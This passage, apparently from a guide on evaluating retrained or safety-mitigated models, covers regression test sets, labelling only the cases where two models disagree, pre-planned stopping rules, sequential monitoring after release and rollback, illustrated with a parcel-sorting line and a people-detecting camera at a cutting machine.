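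After retraining, such a set can quickly show that a version is bad, but it can't replace the full test before release. It is more useful when the mitigation is a separate guard whose effects the team can trace.

Teams can also save money by dropping test questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran a language model ten times, with some randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions, and about 5,600 fell into one of these two groups. Removing such questions cut the test nearly in half, and the remaining ones still contained 86% and 89% of the flips for two compressed versions of the model. This suits compression, which changes a model only slightly. It is riskier after a safety mitigation, because the model could start failing questions it always answered correctly before, and those failures could go unnoticed.

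*Pay Only for Disagreement* suggests a safer way to save money for teams that have plenty of test inputs but have to pay someone to determine the right answers. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy on that input is the same. If the parcel line has two handling lines, the company has to check only the 70 parcels that the models sorted differently, instead of all 2,000. If the models disagree on less than 1% of parcels, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point on those parcels, and nobody has to check any of them. The company still needs the right answers to measure whether the new model meets its floors.

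### When to stop and withdraw the mitigation

If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the company should reject the new model. If the interval includes the margin, as it does with the 2,000 parcels, the company can test more parcels. It should do so only under a plan it made beforehand, because adding a few hundred at a time until the result looks good is another way of trying until something passes.

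Retraining again makes little sense if the team has used up its attempts, if each version improves performance on one subgroup but worsens it on another, or if the expected loss is so close to the margin that no practical test could confirm that it falls within it. In these cases, adding a safeguard outside the model or narrowing the model's use may reduce the risk with fewer drawbacks.

Stopping rules for the period after release also have to account for repeated checks. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a team runs it daily, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent checks is 79%. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points to sequential tests for monitoring released models. These control the risk of error across all the checks together. A simple version allows a 2.5% risk at the first check, 1.25% at the second and half as much each time after that, so the total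 never exceeds 5%. In ISO's draft on neural networks, the risk assessment determines the frequency of checks, with more frequent checks expected for high-risk uses.

For the cutting machine, the team could begin with 100 staged approaches with the blade disconnected, and withdraw the retrained model as soon as it misses a fourth person. A model that misses 1% of people, the most the criterion allows, would be withdrawn only about 2% of the time, while one that misses 4% would be withdrawn about 57% of the time. The trial would therefore catch many bad models early, but a model that passes still needs the full test.

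A team can withdraw a mitigation quickly only if it has kept every part of the old system, including any guard fitted to the old model, such as Anthropic's probe.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure automatically returns to the old model when a new one fails. That makes sense on the parcel line if the old model meets the company's floors. But the old camera at the cutting machine fails the criterion for missed people, so if the retrained camera fails too, the team should put up a fence or keep the machine switched off in dusty air until it has a system that passes.
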